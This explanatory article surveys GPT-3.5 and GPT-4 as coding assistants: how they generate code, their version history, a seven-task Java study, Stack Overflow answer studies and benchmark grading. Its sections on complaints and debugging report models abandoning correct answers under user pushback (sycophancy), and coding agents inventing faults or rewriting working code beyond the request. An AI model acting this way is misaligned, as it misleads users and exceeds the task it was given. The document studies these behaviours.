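# GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as coding assistants: answering questions, writing reliable code and debugging

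## The two models and the work of a coding assistant

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are large language models from OpenAI. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT, the free chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, and GPT-4 became available to paying ChatGPT subscribers in March 2023. They were the first general-purpose chat models that large numbers of programmers used. Older tools such as GitHub Copilot, which ran on an OpenAI model tuned on public code, mostly completed lines that a programmer had begun to type in an editor. With a chat model, the programmer could also ask why a line was wrong, object to the answer and get another one.

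### From a prompt to a program

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. It works in tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a bracket or a run of spaces. In *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), the announcement of a later and smaller model, OpenAI estimates that a million tokens fill roughly 2,500 pages of an ordinary book, which is about 400 tokens per page.

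According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first trained the model to predict the next token in public and licensed documents, then adjusted it with human feedback. The report doesn't give the model's size or explain how OpenAI put the training data together, so outsiders cannot look up whether the data included a given test problem, which is known as contamination. OpenAI (2022) gave more detail about the feedback stage for ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a second model to imitate these rankings and used its scores to train ChatGPT further. OpenAI conceded that this stage had "no source of truth" and that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers, which in programming means functions that read well but don't work.

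When someone asks for a Java function that returns the larger of two numbers, the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the first token of the reply. The software around it picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then scores the vocabulary again for the longer text. A few dozen rounds later, the reply may have reached `return a > b ? a :`, where `b` now has by far the highest score. The process continues until the model produces a special token that ends the reply. It never erases a token, so if an early one commits the program to an unsuitable library, later tokens will tend to fit that library.

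How the software picks depends on a setting called temperature. It turns the scores z into probabilities by the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Say the model is in the middle of a loop condition and only two candidates matter: `<`, with a score of 2, and `<=`, with a score of 1. At T = 1 the software picks `<` about 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 that rises to 88%, at T = 2 it falls to 62%, and as T approaches zero the top candidate wins every time. If `<` is correct, then at T = 1 roughly one answer in four has a loop that runs once too often, from the same model and the same prompt. Researchers who use the developer interface (the API, through which one program sends prompts to another) can set the temperature themselves. ChatGPT's web page offered no such control, so a study that pasted each question into it once has measured a single draw. One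 remedy is to sample several answers and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes the tests.

The prompt, the earlier conversation and the reply so far must all fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. From November 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the developers' version of GPT-3.5, had a standard window of 16,000 tokens, or about 40 book pages. A special version of GPT-4 had a window of 32,000. Neither window could hold a sizable software project, so the user had to choose which files to paste in, and the model had no access to the rest.

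The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. When OpenAI gave paying users web browsing in September 2023, its *ChatGPT release notes* announced that ChatGPT was "no longer limited to data before September 2021". An old cutoff matters to programmers because libraries change. The Python library pandas, for example, removed its `DataFrame.append` function in April 2023. A model with a 2021 cutoff had been trained on years of code that used the function and no notice of its removal, so it was likely to keep producing it. OpenAI can also change a model's cutoff without changing the model's name. In January 2025 it moved the cutoff of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, from November 2023 to June 2024, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

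### Writing code without running it

In the basic chat setting, neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 could run a program. If a user asked what a loop would print, the model generated a likely-looking output token by token, as it would any other text. Writing a program and working out what it does are rather different skills. Moussiades and Zografos (2023), in *OPENAI'S GPT4 AS CODING ASSISTANT*, mention earlier research in which the largest models solved nearly 60% of a set of short Python problems but struggled to predict what the generated programs would output for a given input.

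The first sample conversation in OpenAI's launch post for ChatGPT is a debugging request in which ChatGPT makes a mistake. A user pastes a fragment of Go code and complains that an error never surfaces. ChatGPT asks for more context, gets a little, and suggests that a certain channel "is never closed". (A channel passes values between parts of a Go program that run at the same time.) But the second statement of the pasted code closes the channel when the function returns. ChatGPT's fix adds a line that closes it a second time, which crashes a Go program. Running the repaired function once would have exposed the mistake. ChatGPT did hedge its reply heavily, and it ended by asking what happened when the user ran the code.

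OpenAI began to fill this gap on 23 March 2023, when it offered people on a waiting list a code interpreter, an experimental ChatGPT model that could use Python. Subscribers to the paid Plus plan got it in beta from 6 July. Everybody else still got only text, as did researchers who sent prompts through the developer interface, unless they wrote their own software to run the answers and return the results to the model. How to interpret a study's score depends heavily on whether the model could get this feedback.

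### What programmers asked for, and how researchers graded it

Moussiades and Zografos, two computer scientists in Greece, divided the work of a coding assistant into three jobs, and the division is a handy one:

- **Answering questions.** One of their prompts reads: "Does Java support passing a function as an argument to a function?"
- **Writing code.** They asked for a Java function that raises a real number to a whole-number power, without the built-in one.
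- **Debugging.** They pasted in a program that crashed, named the error message and asked for an explanation and a corrected version.

Real requests mix these jobs. Someone who asks for help with debugging usually wants an explanation as well as new code, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. It is still useful to separate the jobs because they need different kinds of grading.

An explanation has no output to check, so someone has to read it. Moussiades and Zografos had a human expert judge the answers to their questions. Experts can spot an answer that is correct but useless, or a good answer with one false sentence in it. But they are slow and expensive, which keeps samples small, and some are stricter than others. The results also depend on what readers are asked to judge. OpenAI compared its two models on 5,214 user prompts. It hired people to judge whether each response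 was what the user would have wanted, without telling them which model had written it. The judges preferred GPT-4's response on 70.2% of the prompts. However, the prompts covered many subjects, and a preference is weaker evidence than a check of correctness, because a reader who doesn't run the code can easily favour the tidier of two functions even if it is broken.

Code can be checked more mechanically with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on a chosen input and check the output. A unit test for a power function might call it with 2 and 3 and check that the result is 8. A second might call it with 2 and −1 and expect 0.5. A function that ignores negative exponents passes the first test and fails the second, so researchers who wrote only the first would count it as correct. Unit tests are easy to repeat thousands of times and give the same result each time if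 the code behaves consistently, but they cover only the inputs that someone thought to test.

The third option is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Unlike a unit test, it can read explanations, and it costs far less than an expert, but it makes errors of its own.

### Versions, and what remains of them

The names "GPT-4" and "GPT-3.5 Turbo" have each referred to different versions of a model over time. To give developers something stable, OpenAI sold snapshots, which are dated, fixed versions. GPT-4-0613 is the version of 13 June 2023, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had snapshots such as 0301, 0613, 1106 and 0125. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of retired models, records that by 2026 the plain name `gpt-3.5-turbo` pointed to the 0125 snapshot and `gpt-4` to the 0613 one. A 2023 study that gives only the name `gpt-3.5-turbo` must have used a snapshot older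 than 0125, and the reader has to guess which one from the date of the experiment.

It is even harder to tell which version of the model was tested in studies that used the ChatGPT web page. By mid-February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI had announced four rounds of changes to the model or its performance. A user on the company's developer forum, in the thread *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)*, wrote without citing a source that the "GPT-4" in ChatGPT had been some version of GPT-4 Turbo since November 2023. If this is right, studies that tested "GPT-4" through the web page in 2024 tested GPT-4 Turbo rather than the original GPT-4.

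GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o are later models than GPT-4, so their scores don't directly measure GPT-4's performance. The table gives the dates for all four models.

| Model | First release | Left ChatGPT | Left the developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022, in ChatGPT | 18 July 2024 (Enterprise customers a week later) | Last snapshot due out 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 30 April 2025 | 23 October 2026 |
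| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023, for developers | No separate date | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 13 February 2026 | First snapshot due out 23 October 2026; last two due out 14 January 2027 |

GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, and GPT-4o replaced GPT-4. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o around the launch of GPT-5, then restored it after some paying users complained that they wanted more time. OpenAI (2026) explained this when it announced the final date for GPT-4o's withdrawal.

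Developers kept access much longer, but lost it one snapshot at a time. In September 2024, OpenAI shut down the 0301 and 0613 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the ones available for most of 2023. The original GPT-4 snapshot, 0314, lasted until 26 March 2026. OpenAI then set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the remaining versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, except for a few it had scheduled to shut down earlier. Four days after that date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that GPT-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo were gone. The report doesn't mention GPT-3.5, but by November OpenAI no longer listed it among the models awaiting shutdown. Two GPT-4o snapshots, from August and November 2024, were still on that list and still usable.

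So a researcher who doubts a published score for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 can no longer rerun the experiment through the ordinary interface. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but this is unlikely to help a university group with a small budget. The researcher can still check any prompts, answers and tests that the original researchers saved.

Price also affected this evidence. GPT-4-0314 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 cost $1.50 and $2. For the same money, a research group could collect at least twenty times as many answers from the weaker model.

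Coding assistants in late 2026 work differently from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to OpenAI, its coding agent, Codex, works on a task in an isolated workspace that holds the project's files and tools, and can continue while the user's computer is asleep; it also reviews proposed changes to a project, scans code for security problems and prepares fixes for them. Scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are historical measurements, well below what current models achieve on the same work.

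## A seven-task comparison of the two models in Java

In September 2023, Moussiades and Zografos gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same seven tasks through ChatGPT's web page: three questions to answer, two programs to write and two programs to debug. A human expert judged most of the answers. For one program, a function that computes powers, they compared the output with that of Java's built-in `Math.pow`.

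| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three programming questions | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Power function | Worked; much less accurate after a complaint | Worked; switched to a more precise number type after a complaint |
| Tic-tac-toe | Correct on the third version | Correct at once |
| Tic-tac-toe, with a computer player added | No working player | Working player |
| Program that crashes with an `IndexOutOfBoundsException` | Fixed | Fixed |
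| Program that computes the union of two sets wrongly | Fixed, but also reported a fault that wasn't there | Fixed, but also reported a fault that wasn't there |

Seven tasks are too few to give useful percentages, but they are small enough to check by hand. After such a check, two of the paper's judgements look doubtful, one on the power function and the other on the set program.

### The questions and the game

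The Java question quoted earlier, whether a program can pass a function as an argument to another function, is typical of what programmers ask. In practice it can, using lambda expressions, a short notation for functions that Java has had since version 8 was released in 2014. Seven years of tutorials on the subject appeared before the models' 2021 training cutoff, so a failure by either model would have been surprising.

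The models differed more clearly on tic-tac-toe. GPT-4's first program met all the requirements, while GPT-3.5 needed three versions. Before each new version, the user had to play the game, notice what was wrong and describe it. An experienced programmer can do that quickly, but a beginner may not know what to report.

Moussiades and Zografos then asked for a computer opponent based on minimax, a method for choosing moves in two-player games. The program tries every possible continuation from the current position and scores each finished game +1 for its own win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It then works backwards, taking the highest available score on its own turns and assuming that the opponent will choose the lowest on theirs. For example, if the opponent's replies to move A lead to a draw or a win for the program, and the replies to move B lead to a win or a loss for the program, then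 A is worth 0 and B is worth −1, so the program plays A.

Tic-tac-toe players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders, so a computer can search them all. The difficult part is writing a function that calls itself, switches sides at each level and takes back each trial move before trying the next. Moussiades and Zografos considered the task far from easy, but they report that GPT-4 managed it with ease. GPT-3.5 never produced a working computer player. This is the clearest difference between the two models in the study, although minimax for tic-tac-toe is a standard student exercise, and GPT-4's training data may well have included many solutions.

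### A power function that was already accurate

The other writing task was the function that raises a real number to a whole-number power. Moussiades and Zografos ran the first versions, compared them with `Math.pow`, and told the models there were "significant discrepancies". The models then rewrote their functions. Whether the complaint was fair depends on how a computer stores large numbers.

A Java `double`, the usual type for real numbers, keeps 53 significant binary digits and an exponent, so it can represent only some numbers exactly. The distance between neighbouring doubles, called an ulp ("unit in the last place"), grows with their size. Between 2^k and 2^(k+1), it is 2^(k−52). Just above 1, it is about 0.0000000000000002. Just above 2^53, or about 9 quadrillion, it is 2, so a double cannot hold the odd number 9,007,199,254,740,993. When a result falls between two doubles, the computer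 rounds it to one of them.

One of the test cases was 502^9. The result lies between 2^80 and 2^81, where neighbouring doubles are 2^28 apart, or 268,435,456. That is exactly the discrepancy between the generated function and `Math.pow`:

| | Value for 502^9 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| `Math.pow` | 2,024,573,063,252,673,048,870,912 | 104,281,600 too low |
| Exact result | 2,024,573,063,252,673,153,152,512 | None |
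| Generated function | 2,024,573,063,252,673,317,306,368 | 164,153,856 too high |

The two outputs differ by 268 million, or one part in 7.5 quadrillion. An error of that proportion in the distance from the Earth to the Sun would be about a fiftieth of a millimetre. The outputs are adjacent doubles, with the exact result between them. `Math.pow` returned the closer one, and the generated function returned the other.

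A sensible program can return the wrong neighbour. One common method, exponentiation by squaring, computes 502^2, squares it to get 502^4, squares that to get 502^8, and multiplies by 502 to get 502^9. The first two results fit exactly in a double, but the computer has to round the third up by 139,008. The last multiplication enlarges this error to 69,782,016, which is just enough to push the final rounding to the upper neighbour. Repeatedly multiplying by 502 takes more steps but happens to give the lower one.

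`Math.pow` isn't exact either. One version in OpenJDK, the open-source project that develops Java, takes the logarithm of the base, multiplies it by the exponent and converts the product back, using extra digits to limit the error. The function's documentation, which Tutorialspoint reproduces, requires a result within 1 ulp of the exact one. According to OpenJDK, when a double can't represent the result exactly, this permits "either of the two floating-point values which bracket the exact result". So `Math.pow` could have returned the generated function's answer for 502^9 without breaking its specification. In 2014, a Java 8 user reported to OpenJDK that `Math.pow` gave slightly different results on repeated calls with identical inputs.

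The prompt asked the models to fix something that was almost as accurate as the number format allows. A good reply would have pointed this out and asked whether the user needed exact results. Instead, both models changed their method.

GPT-3.5 switched to a Taylor series, which approximates a function by adding up the terms of a polynomial, and the results became far worse. The standard way to do this is to write 502^9 as e^z, where z = 9 × ln 502 ≈ 55.97, and add up 1 + z + z²/2! + z³/3! + .... For a z this large, the terms keep growing until about the 56th. A program that stopped after 20 terms would return roughly a hundred-millionth of the correct answer.

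GPT-4 switched to `BigDecimal`, a Java class that stores decimal numbers with as many digits as the programmer specifies. This was a reasonable response to the complaint as worded. `BigDecimal` can compute 502^9 exactly, and rounding that result to a double gives the same value as `Math.pow`. Moussiades and Zografos credit GPT-4 with a significant improvement in accuracy, but on 502^9 the switch could at most reduce the error from 0.61 ulp to 0.39.

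For negative exponents, the paper's claim of improvement isn't supported by its own figures. GPT-4's mean deviation from `Math.pow` rose from 1.7E-22 before the complaint to 2.2E-2 (0.022) after it. The true values in this part of the test are at most 0.002, so a function that always returned zero would have had a smaller mean deviation. The printed exponent may therefore be a misprint for −22. Even then, the deviation would have risen by about 30%, though this would hardly matter, since doubles near 502^−2 are about 8.5 × 10^−22 apart.

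`BigDecimal` needs the most care with negative exponents. The decimal expansion of 1/502 never ends, so the program has to cut it off somewhere. If it keeps ten decimal places, 502^−4 (about 0.0000000000157) becomes zero.

Later models are much better at floating-point arithmetic when a prompt asks about it directly. Taldir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification*, gave 17 models short C programs with sample inputs and asked which of six kinds of numerical error, if any, each input would cause. The models dated from October 2023 to February 2026. Recent ones scored above 0.90 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Across all 17 models, the average F1 was 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.61 for cancellation, the loss of accurate digits when a program subtracts two nearly equal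 numbers. No prompt included a user insisting that something was wrong.

### Complaints about correct answers

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, without new evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes earlier research that attributes this to training, because the people who rate answers tend to favour agreeable answers over correct ones, and so do the models trained on their ratings. The complaint about the power function is slightly different because it rested on evidence. The numbers did differ, and only the word "significant" was misleading.

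*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of complaints with much less content on ten models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Each model first answered a question with a known correct answer, such as one about science or a contract. A simulated user then replied with one of five challenges, such as "I don't think so, are you sure?" GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 54.9% of its correct answers, and GPT-4 changed 10.4%. Both changed wrong answers more often (79.7% and 30.3%), but they had started with many more correct answers than wrong ones, so accuracy fell by 19.7 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 6.4 for GPT-4.

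The wording mattered a lot. Averaged over all ten models, "Are you absolutely certain about that?" reduced accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" reduced it by 22.9. None of the tasks involved programming, so the percentages don't carry over directly to code. Still, the gap between the models fits the results for the power function, where GPT-3.5 abandoned a good method for a bad one and GPT-4 at least chose a suitable tool.

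Newer models can still have this problem. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions and challenged every answer in separate conversations. The table shows how many initially correct answers became wrong.

| Model | Correct at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 133 | 72 | 30 |
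| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its correct answers to a mild question but fewer than a quarter to a flat contradiction, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern. Ranking models by their response to a single phrase would therefore be rash. Test design also matters, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that moving an instruction from the user's challenge to the original question reversed the measured effect between two models.

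The second round of the Java study's power task therefore tested both numerical programming and resistance to a misleading complaint. Giving both values for 502^9 and asking whether the difference mattered would have been a more neutral prompt.

### The two bugs and the fault in `resize`

The first debugging task was a program that stopped with an `IndexOutOfBoundsException`. Java raises this error when a program asks for a position that doesn't exist, for instance in a list. A typical case looks like this:

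```java
for (int i = 0; i <= list.size(); i++)
    System.out.println(list.get(i));
```

The first line makes `i` count from 0 up to and including the size of the list. The second prints the item at position `i`. A list of three items has positions 0, 1 and 2, so the program crashes on the fourth pass, when `i` is 3. Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the error. Both models fixed the program they received. Errors of this type are relatively easy to diagnose because the name of the exception describes the problem and Java normally reports the line where it occurred.

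The second program didn't crash. It was meant to compute the union of two sets, which contains every value found in either set, once each. It stored the values in an array and, before adding one, checked whether the array already contained it. The fault was in that check. Reduced to its essentials, the logic is:

```java
for (int i = 0; i <= index; i++)
    if (set[i] == value) return;
set[index] = value;
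index++;
```

Here `index` is the next free position. The first line loops through the array up to and including that position. The second exits the method if it finds the value, since a set shouldn't contain it twice. The last two lines store a new value and advance `index`. The bug arises because Java fills a new array of whole numbers with zeros. Suppose the array holds only the value 5, at position 0, so `index` is 1. If the program tries to add 0, the loop finds a 0 in the empty slot at position 1, and the method returns as if 0 were already stored. The set can never receive a 0, but every other number works, so a tester who left 0 out of the sample data would miss the bug. As before, replacing `<=` with `<` fixes it.

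Both models corrected this method, called `add`, and another called `generateSet`. But they also reported a fault in a third method, `resize`, which copies the values into an array of a different length. According to GPT-4, `resize` returned an array of the old length when called with a greater length. Moussiades and Zografos found that both models were wrong about `resize`. The models had rewritten a working method, and their new versions could no longer make an array shorter.

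Moussiades and Zografos considered this harmless on the grounds that the program doesn't need to shrink an array. That is hard to reconcile with their own expected output, in which an array of ten slots ends up with seven values, so something has to remove the three unused slots. If `resize` can't do it, the result ends in three extra zeros, unless the rewritten `generateSet` trims the array in some other way. Because 0 can be a member of these sets, a reader of the output couldn't tell the extra zeros from real values. The expert may still be right that both programs worked, but the reason given for ignoring the change to `resize` is wrong.

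Inventing faults in working code is a general problem. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution, and asked five models whether the code met the requirements. The models included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4. They often rejected correct code, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had found the same tendency and suggested having the model list what the code should do and then check the code against the list, without asking for a fix. Debugging prompts like those in the Java study ask for both an explanation and a fix. The set program did contain real bugs, though, so it wasn't absurd for the models to suspect the neighbouring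 methods.

Modern coding agents can run code, which the two models in the Java study could not, but they still change working programs. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been fixed. The correct response was to leave the program alone, apart from tests and documentation, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

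The prompt strongly affected how often the agents made unnecessary edits. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the program alone in 60.5% of cases. This fell to 36.5% when the prompt told it to edit the code and to 47.5% when the prompt told it to reproduce the bug first, but rose to 88.5% when the prompt also told it to make no changes if the bug was gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the bug was gone in roughly 80% of runs under each of the last two prompts, but only the one that explicitly allowed it to do nothing reduced unnecessary edits. That prompt also made it more likely to leave faulty programs alone. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents programs with an incorrect fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left 81.3% of them unchanged under that prompt, compared with 70.7% when it received only the bug report.

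Agents can keep editing code even without a bug report. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) asked two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, to improve the structure of 60 small, already clean Java projects, each ten times in a row. They used five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. Jiang and colleagues deliberately chose this setup as a severe test, and few real users would repeat the request so many times.

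### How much seven tasks can show

The expert found both models satisfactory on five of the seven tasks (the three questions and the two bugs), so the evidence for GPT-4 comes from the two code-writing tasks. If two models were equally capable and differed on two tasks, the same model would do better on both half of the time by chance. One of the two tasks, the power function, also mostly shows how the models reacted to a misleading complaint.

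The equal scores are weak evidence too. A model that answered only 37% of such questions satisfactorily would still get three out of three about one time in twenty. Moussiades and Zografos ran each task only once per model, so on another run GPT-3.5 might have produced a correct tic-tac-toe game at the first attempt, or failed to produce one at all. All the programs were in Java, which is widely used and has a huge amount of public code, so good results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a rare language.

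One success is enough to show that GPT-4 could, in September 2023, write a working minimax player from a description in ordinary language. GPT-3.5's one failure is less informative, since a different prompt or a second try might have worked.

Moussiades and Zografos also had good reasons to write their own tasks. They wanted to cover all three jobs of an assistant, and they reported finding no earlier evaluation of GPT-4 as a programmer. At least one, *AI-assisted coding* (2023), had appeared that April. Its researchers worked through data science problems with GPT-4 in ChatGPT and had the model tidy up existing code, but they too described their approach as more qualitative than earlier benchmarks. New tasks also reduce the risk of contamination, though this helps little with tic-tac-toe, since any version resembles thousands of others. The set program, with its hand-written `resize` method,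 was probably much less familiar, and both models reported a fault in it that didn't exist.

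## Answering programmers' questions

The three questions in the Java study were too few and too easy to show a difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For harder questions, most researchers used Stack Overflow, a website where programmers post questions, answer each other and vote on the answers. The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, so researchers get real questions and a human answer to compare with the model's.

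GPT-3.5's scores on such questions range from 22% to 56%, depending on the study. The studies used different questions and graded the answers in very different ways.

### One wrong answer and several ways to grade it

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, reproduce a question from a C++ beginner. The beginner's program asks for a position in an array of ten numbers and a new value to store there. It should stop if the position is out of range, but it crashed instead. Reduced to its essentials, the faulty part is:

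```cpp
if (i >= 0 || i < 10) {
    myData[i] = v;
}
if (i < 0 || i >= 10) {
    cout << "Index out of range. Exit.";
    return 0;
}
```

In C++, `||` means "or" and `&&` means "and". Every whole number is either at least 0 or less than 10, so the first condition is always true. If the user enters 5,000, the program writes to memory far outside the array and can crash before it reaches the second check. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow was to replace `||` with `&&` in the first condition.

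ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, wrongly identified the second condition as the bug and changed that line to `i < 0 && i >= 10`. The last sentence of its answer described the new condition as one that "is not possible". No number is both negative and at least 10, so the revised program still writes outside the array and now has no way to stop.

Anyone who knows C++ would mark this answer wrong, and it would fail a unit test that enters 12 and checks for the "out of range" message. But a keyword rule that looked only for `&&` would give it full marks, because the right and wrong answers both recommend replacing `||` with `&&`. A text-similarity measure might also score it highly, since the two answers share much of their vocabulary.

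### Experts who checked every sentence

Kabir and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT. They chose similar numbers of popular and obscure questions, of old and new ones, and of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions. They started a new chat for each question and pasted in its title, text and tags.

Two of the researchers then labelled the answers sentence by sentence, using the accepted answers, official documentation and tutorials as references. They often disagreed on a trial batch of 20 answers, where their Fleiss's kappa was 0.45 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They discussed the disagreements, merged or redefined labels and tried again until they reached 0.83 with 19 labels. They then split the remaining answers between them. The labelling took about 216 person-hours, or 25 minutes per answer.

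Kabir and colleagues found an error in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single false sentence, which is a strict standard. If an answer contains ten statements and each independently has a 93% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.93^10, or 48%, the same as the share of ChatGPT's answers that passed. Real sentences aren't independent, but the calculation shows that a 52% error rate doesn't mean that half the answers were useless. The researchers also noted that some answers were mostly wrong while others had only a few bad lines.

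They sorted the errors into four types. Some answers had more than one, so the shares of incorrect answers add up to more than 100%:

- **Conceptual errors (54%).** ChatGPT misunderstood the question. One person wrote that a web page's "file upload area" wasn't working, meaning the button on the page, and ChatGPT explained how to locate a file on a computer.
- **Factual errors (36%).** ChatGPT made a false claim, for example that a certain function solves the problem, or gave a link that didn't exist.
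- **Code errors (28%).** The example code didn't work or didn't produce the desired result.
- **Terminology errors (12%).** ChatGPT used a wrong term, such as labelling Python code as Perl.

Among the code errors, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were wrong uses of a library or function, and 11% were incomplete code. Only 2% were syntax errors, the kind that a computer reports before it runs the program. (RobustAPI, another benchmark based on Stack Overflow questions, tests for subtler misuse of libraries.)

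| Questions | Answers without errors |
|---|---|
| Popular (top 10% by views) | 55% |
| Average popularity | 46% |
| Unpopular (bottom 10%) | 42% |
| Posted before ChatGPT's release | 53% |
| Posted after ChatGPT's release | 42% |
| Debugging | 45% |
| How-to | 47% |
| Conceptual | 48% |

The differences by popularity and date were statistically significant, but the differences by type were not. Kabir and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT did better when its training data contained more about the topic, which is plausible. But their dividing date, 30 November 2022, tests this only crudely. GPT-3.5's training data ended in 2021, so the "before" group includes more than a year of questions that the model couldn't have seen. Splitting the questions at the training cutoff might have produced a larger difference.

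They also judged 77% of the answers to be verbose, meaning they contained repetition, irrelevant material or unnecessary background. On average, ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones (266 tokens against 214). Debugging answers were the most concise, but 60% of them were still verbose, compared with 87% of how-to answers.

### What programmers overlooked

ChatGPT's errors would matter less if readers could spot them. Kabir and colleagues recruited 12 programmers, 11 of them students, and gave them 20 minutes to compare answers to up to eight of the questions. For each question, they saw ChatGPT's answer and the accepted human answer in the same format and in random order. They could run code and search the web, but not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were incorrect.

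The participants overlooked the errors in incorrect answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Since 62.5% of the eight ChatGPT answers were incorrect, the participants clearly weren't favoring the correct ones. They identified ChatGPT's answer correctly about 81% of the time, so mistaking it for a human's doesn't explain their preferences. When the researchers asked why they had missed errors, seven participants mentioned ChatGPT's thorough, readable and logical-looking explanations. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but there was no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missed errors.

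These percentages are rough because they come from 12 people and 56 comparisons. It is also unclear how well they apply to ordinary use. Participants saw a second answer beside ChatGPT's, and four said they had used one to check the other. ChatGPT users normally see only one answer, which makes errors harder to notice, but they can run the suggested code in their own program to see whether it fixes their problem.

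### Twenty-one questions for GPT-4

Kabir and colleagues also briefly tested GPT-4 on 21 questions drawn at random from those that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly. GPT-4 answered six of them correctly. Because the sample included none of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got right, this 29% is not an estimate of GPT-4's overall accuracy.

If GPT-4 had also correctly answered every question that GPT-3.5 got right, its error rate across all the questions would have been roughly 52% × 15/21, or about 37%. With only 21 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's success rate on them runs from about 11% to 52%, which puts the overall error rate between 25% and 46%. The estimate is also optimistic, since a better model can still fail on questions that a weaker one answered correctly.

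Part of the improvement may come from asking the questions a second time rather than from GPT-4. GPT-3.5 would probably have answered a few of the 21 questions correctly on a second attempt, but Kabir and colleagues didn't rerun it, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to GPT-4.

### Fixed criteria

Expert grading takes 25 minutes per answer, which makes it impractical for comparing dozens of models. For *InfiBench*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) had five specialists write marking criteria for each question in advance, so that software could grade any number of models. The specialists took the questions from Stack Overflow and shortened them to the style of a chat prompt, partly so that a model would benefit less from having memorised the original page. The finished benchmark has 234 questions covering 15 programming languages.

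The specialists could choose from four grading methods:

- **Keywords (57% of questions).** For a question about the limits of `dd()`, a function in the PHP framework Laravel, an answer earns half a point for "override" and half for "dumper" or "dump".
- **Unit tests (19%).** These are for questions that mainly ask for code.
- **Blanks (12%).** The model completes a template such as "Use [blank] instead of [blank]".
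- **Text similarity (12%).** The software measures how much wording the answer shares with a short reference answer. In one example, a similarity of 0.30 earns nothing and 0.51 earns the full point.

Li and colleagues report scores of 70.6% for GPT-4-0613 and 56.5% for GPT-3.5-turbo-0613. Answers could earn partial credit, and only the best of each model's ten answers per question counted, so these scores are not the percentages of questions answered correctly. Counting only the best answer can raise a score a lot. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. Li and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.2, which makes the ten answers more alike and the effect smaller, but a programmer who asks once should still expect a worse result.

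The criteria can also be too harsh. Li and colleagues describe a question about Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. The asker wanted to style an element's direct children, the elements immediately inside it. GPT-4 replied that Tailwind had no direct way to do this and suggested a workaround in a separate style sheet. The answer received no points because it lacked the expected notation, as in `[&>*]:p-4`. Tailwind introduced that notation in version 3.1, released in June 2022, nine months after GPT-4's training cutoff. The answer was out of date, but a human grader might have given some credit for the workaround.

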